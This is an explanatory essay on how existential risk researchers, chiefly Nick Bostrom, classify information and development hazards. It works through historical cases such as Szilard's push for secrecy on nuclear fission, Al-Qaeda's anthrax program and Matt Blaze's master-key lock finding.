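# How existential risk researchers classify hazards from knowledge and technology

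## What is an information hazard, and what exactly is being classified?

Existential risk research is a small academic field, dating from the early 2000s, that studies how humanity could die out or permanently lose most of its potential. Many of the dangers it studies come from things people may learn to do, such as engineering pathogens or building machines more intelligent than themselves, so researchers have tried to classify the ways knowledge and technology can cause harm. In the best-known attempt, *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) catalogued the harms that information can cause even when it is true.

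An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The idea goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), where the definition covers all intelligent life originating on Earth. A worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if humanity survived. A conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not, because humanity could recover. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* (2013) specifies that the extinction must be premature. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that this word is needed because the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity whatever anyone does, so only an early end is a catastrophe in a sense that matters to decisions.

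Knowledge or technology is dual use when it can be used for both benefit and harm. Dual use was central to the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning in Wired (2000). Joy thought commercial nuclear technologies had been reasonably easy to separate from military ones, but that this would not be true of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He expected companies everywhere to pursue these technologies for profit, so governments could not confine the dangerous work to a few national laboratories. Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and, to that end, limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons.

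Bostrom cites Joy's article as a well-known argument for holding back some research, but his own paper has the more modest aim of listing ways in which information can cause harm. It leaves open how common or serious the harms are and what anyone should do about them. *Information Hazards* (2009), a draft of the paper, already contains the central definition in its final wording. The *Review of Contemporary Philosophy* published the paper in 2011.

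### The definition, part by part

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may do harm or enable someone to do it.

Bostrom's definition covers only true information. It excludes the obvious harms of falsehood, as when a patient takes a carcinogenic drug because he wrongly believes it is safe. It also excludes commands, since a dictator who orders an invasion does harm by giving an order, not by revealing a fact. A true report about a false statement does fall under the definition, though. In one of Bostrom's examples, Bob believes that a certain scripture is literally true and that he must obey it, and the scripture contains an instruction to drink sea water. The instruction is presumably bad moral advice, but it is true that the scripture contains it, and learning this would harm Bob.

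Information can be hazardous because it might spread, even if it hasn't yet, so a blueprint locked in a safe can already be a hazard. So can the work that produces it. Bostrom describes a country that invests in better weapons, loses the designs to spies or simple observation, and later has to fight an enemy armed with those weapons.

Knowledge can hurt the person who acquires it, as when a dying mother receives a letter reporting her son's death in a distant war. It can also give somebody the means to hurt others, as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen might. Michael Aird wrote *What are information hazards?* in 2020 for Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, partly because some people were using the term "information hazard" only for knowledge that hurts the knower. That usage leaves out most of the cases that could threaten humanity, since somebody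 who knows how to build a dangerous pathogen may be in no more danger than anyone else. Aird suggested calling the narrower set "knowledge hazards" or "direct information hazards".

Whose harm counts is less clear than the definition suggests. Information that leads the police to a criminal harms the criminal, but Bostrom holds that when a harm is right, its possibility should not be classified as a risk. He also allows that the information is still a hazard from the criminal's point of view. The label therefore depends partly on whose point of view is taken and partly on a moral judgement about whether the harm is deserved. This makes the label ambiguous for trade secrets, since a leak that harms one firm can help its rival. It is much less of a problem for extinction, which would benefit hardly anyone.

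### A risk of harm is not yet net harm

Most of Aird's clarifications of the definition concern the word "risk." Publishing on a technology that looks dangerous may create an information hazard, whether or not the danger turns out to be real. People have to decide whether to publish based on what they know at the time, so a term reserved for guaranteed harms would be useless to them. Aird compares this to the ordinary way of speaking about the risk of dying in a car crash, which is a real risk even for people who will die of something else.

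One reader of the post found this confused and thought it more natural to say that something could be an information hazard without anyone knowing it. The reader has a point, because if a hazard were only what people happened to worry about, nobody could overlook one, and Bostrom wrote his paper because he thought people often do. The two positions are compatible if we judge hazards by the evidence available at the time, including evidence that a paper's author failed to put together. A technology that turned out to be harmless could then still have posed a hazard, and so could a dangerous one whose inventors suspected nothing.

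Information can be hazardous and still be worth sharing. Bostrom writes that a risk attached to some development does not make the development bad on balance, and that it may still be worth pursuing vigorously. Aird makes the same point in a comment below the post, though he says, from memory, that Bostrom's paper did not state it outright. The dying mother's letter is a small example: the news will cause her agony, but she may need it to change her will, and some moral theories hold that a life lived in ignorance of such a thing is a worse life. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it. Calling something an information hazard therefore identifies a possible harm, but someone still has to estimate how large and how likely that harm is and weigh it against the benefits.

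Aird also cautions against applying the label to a whole science, and thinks that calling all of biological research an information hazard is probably unhelpful. If there is no specific reason to expect harm from a piece of information, only a sense that harm is worth bearing in mind, Aird would call it a "potential information hazard". The advice is sound, since a label that fits every experiment cannot help anyone choose between them. But the post offers no test for when a reason is specific enough. That gap matters for the last category in Bostrom's typology, the development hazard, which covers harm that comes from progress in a field as such and may not be traceable to any particular paper.

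### Four things to sort, and one example

Researchers' schemes do not all classify the same kind of object. Bostrom's typology classifies information hazards in two ways. One is by transfer mode, the form in which information passes from one party to another, such as sharing specific data, conveying a general idea or drawing attention to something. The other is by the resulting harm, which can range from strengthening an enemy to spoiling a film. A different approach is to start with a technology and examine what it makes possible for careless people as well as malicious ones. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) instead classifies the vulnerabilities of civilization itself, meaning states of technology that make its devastation very likely unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger.

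One episode from the history of physics fits all four. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had escaped to England from Nazi persecution, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a nucleus struck by one neutron gave off two, each of those could strike another nucleus, and the process would sustain itself. Szilard feared the consequences from the start. The historian Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) how Szilard patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic because they found secrecy alien to science and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was correct for the mechanisms he then had in mind.

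In December 1938, chemists in Germany split uranium with neutrons. Szilard, by now in New York, realized at once that the fragments might give off neutrons of their own. He recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that when he urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, the reply was "Nuts!" Fermi considered a chain reaction a remote possibility, and when pressed put it at ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. The exchange shows why information hazards are defined in terms of risk, since Fermi and Szilard could have agreed on the odds and still disagreed about what caution required.

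In March 1939 the Columbia physicists found the neutrons and asked the *Physical Review* to hold back their papers. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had also found them, and published. Szilard's circle then proposed that laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark exchange manuscripts privately while journals delayed printing. The British were willing. Joliot refused in April because he believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and was annoyed by a mistaken news report that an American group had been first. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history page, says the effort largely collapsed at this point. Weart follows it to the summer of 1940, when American physicists set up their own committee to vet papers and imposed near-total censorship on fission research.

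The general idea of an explosive chain reaction was in the American press by February 1939, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep the important results from military experts. Specific data proved easier to keep secret. In 1940 Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, measured carbon's absorption of neutrons and found it to be very low, which made carbon a suitable material for a reactor. Szilard urged them not to publish the number. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the head of the physics department, eventually asked him to keep the work secret, and the number stayed unpublished. German scientists got the measurement wrong, abandoned carbon, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Nobody can check this, but the case suggests that keeping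 data secret can be worthwhile even after the general idea is public.

Szilard feared in 1939 that Nazi Germany would become stronger, a type of harm Bostrom calls an enemy hazard. This is why the proposed pact left physicists in friendly countries free to read each other's work. The fear was reasonable, because the next French paper, which estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons, prompted scientists in Germany and Britain, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to write to their governments.

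The description changes again when the focus is the technology. A chain reaction can drive a power station or a bomb, so the insight was dual use even if, as Joy argued, people could later keep the civilian and military installations reasonably separate. Joliot's team thought industrial power would come much sooner than weapons, and worried about losing the money to develop it if others published first. The danger also didn't depend on Germany. Even if a pact had kept every result from the Germans, the weapon would still have been possible. The United States dropped the bomb on Japan after Germany's defeat, the Soviet Union tested its own four years after the war, and at the peak of the Cold War there were 70,000 nuclear warheads.

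Civilization's exposure is a separate matter, which Bostrom illustrates by supposing that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard would face the same dilemma he faced in reality, since he could hardly persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the knowledge. But if he failed, any inventive student could make a bomb, and Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. That difficulty comes from physics and industry and doesn't depend on anyone's decision to publish. Szilard had no way of knowing about it in 1933.

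## How does Bostrom's typology sort the ways in which knowledge can harm?

Bostrom sorts information hazards using two lists, one of six modes of information transfer and one of twenty-seven harms in six groups. Each disclosure has a place on both lists. A bomb blueprint in a hostile government's hands, for example, is a data hazard by its form and an enemy hazard by its effect. Combining the lists is supposed to give a finer picture than either would alone, though Bostrom never tabulates all the combinations, and most of his examples illustrate one list at a time.

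### Six forms of transfer

A data hazard is a risk from spreading specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a risk from spreading a general idea, even without the details. The idea of using fission to make a bomb, for example, may be enough to guide a well-prepared developer. Demonstrating that something is possible can also be an idea hazard, because it makes others more likely to try it and succeed. Szilard's circle faced both kinds of hazard, and had more success withholding the measurement of carbon than containing the idea of a chain reaction. How much detail makes information dangerous depends on who receives it, since an expert can start from a hint but a beginner would need full instructions.

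In an attention hazard, someone increases the risk just by pointing to a potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already known. For example, an enemy who follows a public debate about defending against viral attacks may conclude that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives.

A template hazard comes from presenting something that others can copy, even if it has never been put into words. Bostrom's main example is a bad role model, because people model their personalities on others, often without noticing. A competitor can also imitate the way a firm organizes its work.

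A signaling hazard arises when words or actions create a risk by revealing a hidden quality of the person behind them. Some research topics attract cranks, so serious academics avoid them for fear of looking like cranks. Taking up such a topic may unfairly damage an able researcher's reputation. Society may also suffer if the best researchers avoid an important subject, or study it with needlessly elaborate mathematics and expensive equipment because cranks find those hard to imitate.

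Finally, an evocation hazard comes from how information is presented. A vivid description of an event can trigger psychological processes that a dry account of the same event would not.

One message can take several of these forms at once. A vivid newspaper report of a celebrity's suicide may draw a reader's attention to the act, offer a model to imitate and stir dangerous feelings. Bostrom thinks people are especially likely to overlook attention, template, signaling and evocation hazards. One likely reason is that these can arise without anyone revealing a secret, so a reviewer who looks only for secrets will miss them.

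### Why pointing can help an enemy

Bostrom argues that repeating information that is already public can do harm, because it can help an adversary find out which of the countless ways to do damage would serve his goals best. Suppose there are a hundred candidates, only one of them is really effective, and a group can investigate only five. If it picks at random, it has a 5 per cent chance of including the effective one. If its enemies' public debate then narrows the list to ten that still include it, the chance rises to 50 per cent, although nobody has disclosed a technical fact. The better defenders identify their own worst weaknesses, the more an attacker can learn by listening to them. Clumsy attempts at suppression can have the same effect, since an adversary may infer that whatever people are hiding must be valuable.

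How much an adversary gains from information also depends on how much he could discover on his own. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) contrast a few highly sophisticated adversaries with a large number of unsophisticated ones. Sophisticated adversaries have probably found the obvious methods already, or soon will, so defenders can share these widely with little added risk. Unsophisticated adversaries might never find them without help, so when they are the threat, publicizing even an easily rediscovered insight can be risky.

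The argument also depends on public debate being a good guide for attackers. An attacker who pursues the weapon experts consider most potent may waste years if the experts are wrong or if the weapon is beyond the attacker's means.

### Did Western alarm prompt the Japanese and Al-Qaeda programs?

Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples. They write that when Western powers publicly renounced germ warfare at Geneva, Japan learned that those powers thought the weapons useful, and this inspired its own program. They also write that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to begin one. They cite a 2017 survey of biological weapons programs by W. Seth Carus for Japan and a 2002 New Yorker article by Lawrence Wright for Al-Qaeda. The evidence is much better for Al-Qaeda than for Japan.

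The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925, prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that it did not itself restrict acquiring or stockpiling them. The Protocol supposedly inspired Shiro Ishii, an army doctor who later led Unit 731, a secret Japanese unit that infected prisoners in occupied China to develop biological weapons. In *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, the historian Tsuneishi Keiichi (2005) introduces this story with "It is said" and cites no document for it. Pilch and Pomper (2020) tell it as fact and date the inspiration to the time of the Geneva discussions. They add that Japan took part in disarmament talks there in the 1920s but did not ratify the Protocol until 1970.

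Ishii could also have had other influences, since his research laboratory opened in 1932, seven years after the Protocol. By then he had spent two years studying research facilities in America and Europe, where he could have picked up the same idea. Japan had also occupied northeastern China by 1932, which gave him a place to experiment on people in secret. The treaty may well have interested Ishii, but the story is hearsay. Even if it is true, Japan might have started a program without the treaty.

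One of the founders of Al-Qaeda's chemical and biological weapons program described in writing how the group became aware of such weapons. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna discuss his statement in *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, an article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel. After the American-led intervention in Afghanistan, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul that, according to the seller, came from the office of Muhammad Atif, the head of Al-Qaeda's military committee. They contained a message to Atif, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. Zawahiri wrote that Al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to make. A month later the two men started the program, with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. Zawahiri's account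 is very close to the definition of an attention hazard that Bostrom published twelve years later.

Pita and Gunaratna think the enemy in question may have been William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense. In November 1997, Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of him with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

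Accounts differ on where Al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction came from. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced it to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. If Tenet is right, an attack prompted the interest that Zawahiri credited to official warnings, and the label "idea hazard" might fit better, because the cult had demonstrated what a private group could do. Al-Qaeda had a committee for such weapons within the structure it formalized in the early 1990s, and bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. Harmouch (2026) accordingly attributes the group's work to a longstanding ambition. These accounts are compatible with Zawahiri's message if Al-Qaeda already wanted weapons of mass destruction and American warnings turned it toward germs in particular. The message is good evidence that the warnings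 had this narrower effect, but weaker evidence that Al-Qaeda would have left germs alone without them.

Little came of the program. Al-Qaeda's first microbiologist failed to obtain a strain of anthrax that causes disease, and his successor had to abandon the laboratory in October 2001. Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), concludes that terrorists since September 11 have produced only crude weapons of this kind, with low lethality, because the barriers were so high, though he expects artificial intelligence and synthetic biology to lower them. Cohen's bag of sugar had made such an attack seem much easier. Ishii, too, reported to a superior in 1941 that deliberately spreading disease was not as easy as he had once thought. According to Tsuneishi, the Japanese army's large biological attack in Zhejiang in 1942 killed more than 1,700 Japanese soldiers, mostly through cholera.

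Alarm about germ weapons may do some good when it lures a small hostile group with a few thousand dollars into a dead end. But a state that persists with a disappointing weapon can still do enormous harm. Ishii had an army and thousands of staff behind him, and by Pilch and Pomper's conservative estimate, the Japanese program's experiments on captives killed over 10,000 people, and perhaps several hundred thousand more died from its use in the field.

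Two cases are also far too few to show how often warnings inspire anyone. Zawahiri's message survives because he acted on what he had heard, but an adversary who ignores a warning is unlikely to leave a record. Attacks that warnings helped to prevent are just as hard to count.

### Harms from rivals

The first group on Bostrom's list of effects, adversarial risks, covers harm that depends on a rival. An enemy hazard exists when information could make an enemy or potential enemy stronger and so more threatening. For example, a burglar may know where a family keeps its money and when they will be home. Armies use camouflage and counter-intelligence to guard against this hazard.

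Enemy hazards can give a country reason to slow its own military research. Suppose it is far ahead of its enemies, but secrets leak faster as the gap widens, so it can never stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead. Faster research then doesn't lengthen its lead and only brings both sides sooner to weapons that make war more destructive. If there is also a limit to how good a weapon can get, the leader will eventually reach it and the others will catch up. Bostrom suggests that such a country might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead.

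The argument depends largely on how secrets leak. If every discovery took five years to reach the enemy, regardless of the size of the lead, a country that innovated twice as fast would be twice as far ahead, at least until the improvements ran out. The argument therefore supports restraint only where there is evidence that a wider lead is harder to protect.

A competitiveness hazard needs no hostility. In Bostrom's shortest example, a rival job applicant knew more and got the job.

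A commitment hazard arises when learning something weakens a person's position by making it harder for them to commit credibly to a course of action. In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold cannot tell when to swerve, so a rational opponent who sees the blindfold will give way. The blindfolded driver would lose this advantage if he could see the road. Similarly, a country's threat to launch a nuclear first strike may not be believable because carrying it out would do the country too much harm, but it can believably threaten to start a skirmish that might escalate beyond its control. This second threat works only while people are unsure how leaders would behave in a crisis, so reliable information about their behavior could make it useless.

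Knowledge can also make other people hostile to the person who has it, which Bostrom calls a knowing-too-much hazard. When Stalin's second wife apparently killed herself in 1932, the authorities attributed her death to appendicitis. Two doctors refused to sign the false death certificate, and the Soviet state later executed them after a trial allegedly about something else.

### Harms to norms and markets

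Information can harm a society without making any enemy stronger. A norm hazard arises when information changes what people expect of one another in a way that weakens norms that depend on those expectations. Honest people can prosper where corruption is rare, but they lose out to those who cheat where it is common. A true report that officials take more bribes than people had thought could therefore lead more citizens to offer them, and leave the society worse off.

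Bostrom's most precise example, given in a footnote, is of an information cascade, in which people choose one after another and can see what others chose but not what those others knew. Hundreds of fans driving to the Glastonbury music festival come to a junction with vandalized signs. Each dimly remembers the way and has a 2/3 chance of picking the correct road. The first two cars take the same road. The third driver leans toward the other road, but he reasons that his own memory has a 1/3 chance of being wrong, while the chance that the first two drivers are both wrong is only 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. So he follows them.

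The probability that the first two drivers are right and he is wrong is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27. The probability that they are wrong and he is right is 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27. The odds are therefore two to one in favor of following them, and every later driver can reason the same way. But there is a 1/9 chance that the first two drivers are both wrong, in which case every fan gets lost and the festival is canceled.

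If thick fog prevents the drivers from seeing one another, each has to rely on memory, and about two thirds of them arrive. The festival begins, and the lost fans find their way by following the music. Everyone would get lost only if every memory were wrong. The chance of that is (1/3)¹⁰, or about one in 59,000, with ten cars and negligible with hundreds, so the fans are better off knowing less.

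Copying does harm because it can make everyone wrong at once, and the festival needs only some of the fans to find it. Individual choices do not get worse. Suppose that the second driver trusts his own memory when it conflicts with the first car's choice. With probability 4/9 the first two cars then take different roads, their choices cancel out, and the third driver is in the same position as the first. A cascade can still begin later, toward either road. Since any pair of drivers is four times as likely to be right together as wrong together, the crowd eventually settles on the correct road with probability 4/5. A driver far back in the line therefore does better in clear weather than in fog, where he is right only 2/3 of the time. This is a little strained as an example of a norm hazard, because the drivers share no norm, but it proves that true information can leave a group of sensible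 people worse off.

An information asymmetry hazard arises when one party to a transaction can learn something that the others cannot, and a market fails as a result. The seller of a used car usually knows whether it is bad, but buyers don't, so they offer a price that allows for the risk. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them, leaving mostly bad cars for sale.

Health insurance could fail in a similar way if customers could learn a great deal about their future health from genetic tests and the law barred insurers from seeing the results. People at high risk would buy more insurance, and premiums would rise. The higher premiums would drive away people at low risk, which would raise premiums further, and in the extreme case the market would collapse. Bostrom calls the extreme case unrealistic because much of the variation in people's health has nothing to do with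 genes.

### Harms through beliefs and computers

Other hazards depend on error or irrationality. In an ideological hazard, an idea combines with others already in circulation and leads to harm that nobody intended. Bob, whose scripture tells him to drink sea water, is an example. The idea of a nuclear bomb also needs other ideas to do harm, since it is harmless to someone who knows no physics. Bostrom distinguishes the two cases because a bomb-maker's other beliefs are correct and help him reach his goal, whereas Bob's mislead him.

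To apply the label, though, one has to decide whose beliefs are false, which is often what people are arguing about. Bostrom doesn't claim to have a method for this. He points out that the ideology of the American civil rights movement helped reduce discrimination, and that telling good ideologies from bad may be no easier than telling good policies from bad.

Computers need a group of their own because they also process and pass on information. An information system hazard is a risk that certain inputs or interactions will make a non-human information system behave badly, as when a virus corrupts the software behind a financial market. The cause or the spread of the damage has to be informational, so a laptop that breaks when its owner drops it doesn't count. A system can also do harm while working as its designers intended. A trustworthy government might build a database on its citizens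 and leave it to a less trustworthy successor. Bostrom imagines a modern Stalin going through old emails and search queries that his enemies wrote before he came to power, when they had no reason to be careful. He generally keeps robot hazards and artificial intelligence hazards apart from information system hazards, because the danger comes from what the machine can do. Development hazards, which don't depend on any existing rivalry, form the last group.

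The remaining types are mostly smaller in scale or special cases of those above. The examples in the table are Bostrom's.

| Group | Hazard | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial risks | Intellectual property | A rival firm obtains knowledge that a company relied on | A competitor takes a product apart to learn how it works |
| Social organization and markets | Unveiling | People lose a shared ignorance that supported a market or policy | Elites stop supporting a safety net once they are sure their families will never need it |
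| | Recognition | Public acknowledgment ruins a useful pretense | Two gentlemen can no longer ignore that one of them has broken wind |
| Irrationality and error | Distraction and temptation | Information draws the mind to something a person wants to avoid | A recovering alcoholic reads a vivid description of a fine wine |
| | Role model | A bad example shapes someone's character or conduct | Children pick up habits from delinquent friends |
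| | Biasing | A true fact triggers or strengthens a bias | A high number on a wheel of fortune raises people's guesses about how many countries Africa has |
| | De-biasing | A person loses a bias that was useful | Inventors learn their real chances of success and give up |
| | Neuropsychological | The brain reacts badly because of how it is built | Flashing lights cause epileptic seizures |
| | Information-burying | Irrelevant material hides what matters | Lawyers bury an incriminating document in a mass of archives |
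| Valuable states and activities | Psychological reaction, including disappointment | News causes distress | A dying mother learns of her son's death |
| | Spoiler | Early disclosure ruins suspense | Bostrom's grandfather hints at the result of a soccer match |
| | Mindset | Someone's basic attitude changes for the worse | Too much history saps a person's zest for life, as Nietzsche feared |
| | Belief-constituted value | Having the knowledge makes a life worse, whatever it feels like | Someone loses an innocence that was valuable for its own sake |
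| | Embarrassment (mixed) | Disclosure hurts a person's feelings or reputation | Members of a Federal Reserve committee voice less dissent once it publishes detailed transcripts |

These types overlap, and Bostrom doesn't claim otherwise. Some are named for what is harmed, such as a norm or a pleasant surprise, and others for the process that causes the harm. His table lists embarrassment as "mixed" because it commonly combines distress with the loss of a competitive position. The list is better for checking whether one has forgotten a kind of harm than for assigning each harm to a single type.

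### A master key on both lists

In many buildings, each lock opens with its own key and with a master key that opens every door. In 2002 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Labs, used ideas from cryptography to find that someone with the key to one lock could easily obtain a master key. *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003) lists offices, schools, businesses, apartment complexes and dormitories among the places at risk. A preprint, *Cryptology and Physical Security*, appeared in October 2002. The New York Times reported the finding on the front page of its business section in January 2003, and the magazine IEEE Security & Privacy published the paper later that year as *Rights Amplification in Master-Keyed Mechanical Locks*.

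In *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003), Blaze recalls that most letters from furious locksmiths complained both that everyone already knew about the method and that it was much too dangerous to publish. He thought these complaints cancelled each other out.

Locksmiths do seem to have known the method already. Blaze wrote in the paper that he could hardly be the first to find it, and people soon found internet posts on making master keys that were up to fifteen years old. Robert Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, wrote on a security mailing list that the techniques were over a century old and familiar to anyone who had taken the trade association's course on master keys. It is less certain that anyone had properly published the method. Len Sassaman (2003) was fairly sure that locksmiths' journals had, but said he would have to search for proof, and Blaze had not found it in the literature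 on locks.

The disclosure fits several of Bostrom's categories for how information is transferred. The paper was a data hazard where it gave a dishonest tenant instructions he lacked. The newspaper story could be an idea hazard for readers who had never imagined that such a thing was possible, and it was an attention hazard for a burglar who could have found the old postings but had never thought to look. The attention hazard makes the locksmiths' complaints more consistent than Blaze allowed, because a method can be common knowledge in a trade and still become more dangerous when it reaches the front page. It is unclear whether the story made this method more dangerous, since professional burglars may already have known it and Blaze gives no figures for break-ins before or after the story.

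Sorting by effect shows that both publication and the trade's silence harmed building owners. Publication created an enemy hazard because it made thieves who learned the method more capable. Before that, Blaze was told, the industry had known of the weakness for more than half a century without warning its customers. Some lock designs resisted the attack, but buyers who had never heard of the weakness had no reason to prefer them, and the better designs faded from the market. This is an information asymmetry hazard, much like the one in the used car market, and publication reduced it. According to Sassaman, the prevailing view in the trade was that users are not the best judges of the threats they face. If that view is right, many customers may have lost little by their ignorance, because they never needed a better lock.

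Deciding who was right would require knowing how many thieves learned the method from Blaze and how many owners replaced their locks. Bostrom doesn't specify how frequent or severe the harms in any of his categories are, and he says his examples are meant to clarify the concepts, not to describe particular events in detail. His table gives equal space to minor harms, such as a spoiled soccer match, and serious ones, such as an enemy obtaining a stolen weapon design.

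## What is a development hazard, and where does the category end?

The development hazard is the only member of the last group in Bostrom's list of effects, and it includes some of the gravest existential risks. Bostrom defines it as a risk that progress in a field of knowledge will increase technological, organizational or economic capabilities, with bad consequences that don't depend on any particular existing rivalry.

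### Progress, capabilities and independence

The harm from a development hazard comes from what a field learns over many years. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, physicists who had entered the profession for the joy of discovery found themselves complicit in perhaps 200,000 deaths. Bostrom also includes earlier basic research in quantum and particle physics, which laid the foundations for the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the bomb. He thinks the physicists' lack of foresight was perhaps excusable, though Szilard's example suggests that they could have foreseen much of the harm as early as 1933. He is less forgiving of scientists today, who know what happened.

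In Bostrom's example from biology, a capability grows while the published information stays the same. The genomes of Ebola, Marburg, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus are in the public domain. People's ability to use them grows as machines that synthesize DNA improve and spread, and as researchers learn to make microbes deadlier or more resistant to countermeasures. Bostrom also lists artificial intelligence and molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of building things with molecular precision that might produce weapons more powerful than hydrogen bombs.

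Surveillance is probably Bostrom's best example of an organizational capability, although he doesn't sort his examples this way. A government could use cameras everywhere, face recognition, effective lie detection, psychiatric drugs, neural implants, or a social science that predicted what triggers unrest to help control its people. He thinks such tools could, at worst, make a totalitarian regime permanent, possibly worldwide.

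Including economic capabilities makes the category much wider. Growth brings more money for research, better infrastructure and a more educated workforce, so it speeds up every dangerous field to some extent. To show that the category isn't limited to sinister breakthroughs, Bostrom includes medical and agricultural advances that reduce infant mortality. These can pose a development hazard because the population may grow too large, with effects on conflict, income per person and the environment.

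Independence from existing competition means that the danger would exist even if today's rivals were different or had made peace. People may still use the technology to fight.

### Where a rival's gain ends and a general danger begins

Bostrom calls the line between development hazards and adversarial risks "somewhat vague", and one technology can pose both. He classifies a risk as an enemy hazard or a competitiveness hazard if the feared harm is that an enemy or competitor will become stronger relative to us. Development hazards come from technologies that are likely to cause a severe accident or that lend themselves to abuse by a wide range of individuals, groups or states.

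This suggests a test for separating development hazards from adversarial risks. A harm is a development hazard if it would remain even without the rival whose gain is feared, and an adversarial risk otherwise.

In 1939 the rival was Nazi Germany. Without it, nobody would have feared a German bomb, but the weapon would still have been possible. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Bostrom considers that fear reasonable at the time, although it proved unfounded. The physicist Richard Feynman later thought that this fear had justified his decision to join, but that he had failed morally by not reconsidering once it was clear that Germany had no bomb and could be defeated without one. By then the enemy hazard was gone, but the development hazard was growing as the work continued.

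Whether a danger counts as a development hazard can depend on the date. Bostrom's examples of harm from nuclear development include an all-out war between NATO and the Soviet Union, which could have killed more than a billion civilians. In 1939 that war would have counted as a development hazard, because NATO didn't exist and nobody had a nuclear weapon. For a NATO official in 1962, a better Soviet warhead was clearly an enemy hazard. The classification changes because of the word "extant" in Bostrom's definition. Once a rivalry forms around a technology, part of the general danger becomes a danger from a particular rival.

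Electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics with a burst of energy, show why the test is to imagine the rival gone rather than to imagine everyone having the technology. Bostrom suggests that the United States might hold back from developing these weapons because it relies so heavily on electronics that they would help its adversaries more than they would help it. If everyone had the weapons, that disadvantage would remain, and we would wrongly class it as a development hazard. Without adversaries, the disadvantage disappears, but a terrorist group, or a state that is not yet anyone's enemy, might still use such a weapon against a city full of computers.

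A technology prone to accidents can do harm without any rivalry. If a laboratory makes a virus more contagious and the virus escapes, the outbreak is just as bad whether or not the laboratory has rivals. Rivalry can still make the accident more likely, for example when two laboratories race each other and skip precautions. But the category depends on what the harm consists of, which can differ from what causes it. By Bostrom's criterion, such an accident is still a development hazard, because the harm is the outbreak and not the advantage that either laboratory gains. The best remedy might nevertheless be to end the race.

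The test leaves some cases unclear because Bostrom's definition of an enemy hazard also covers potential enemies. Anyone who might misuse a technology is a potential enemy of somebody, so the definition, read broadly, would make almost all deliberate misuse an enemy hazard. His phrase about a wide range of abusers suggests a limit, with dangers from one or two identifiable governments counting as enemy hazards and dangers from almost anyone counting as development hazards. A weapon that a dozen states could build falls somewhere between, and people who agree on the facts could reasonably classify it differently.

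### How a military leader can lose by advancing too fast

Bostrom's argument for slowing military research raises another borderline case. If secrets leak faster as a country's lead over its enemies grows, a country far ahead may gain little from faster research, because both sides then get more destructive weapons sooner. He thinks a country already dominant in conventional weapons could harm itself by rushing to build a fission bomb long before its enemies could have built one. The same goes for rushing to build a fusion bomb while it is safely ahead in fission bombs.

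To calculate how fast the leakage has to increase, suppose that the leader develops r generations of weapons a year and is G generations ahead, and that its enemy learns about new weapons only through leaks. The lead stabilizes when secrets leak as fast as the leader produces them.

If leakage grows in proportion to the gap, at a rate of cG where c is a constant, the lead settles at r/c, and doubling the pace of research doubles the lead. Proportional leakage is therefore not enough for Bostrom's conclusion. If the rate is cG², the lead settles at √(r/c), and doubling the pace lengthens it by only about 41 per cent. In Bostrom's extreme case, where a country can't keep more than one generation secret, faster research doesn't lengthen the lead at all. Under all three assumptions, the enemy eventually advances at the same pace as the leader, so doubling the pace doubles how fast both sides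 acquire deadlier weapons.

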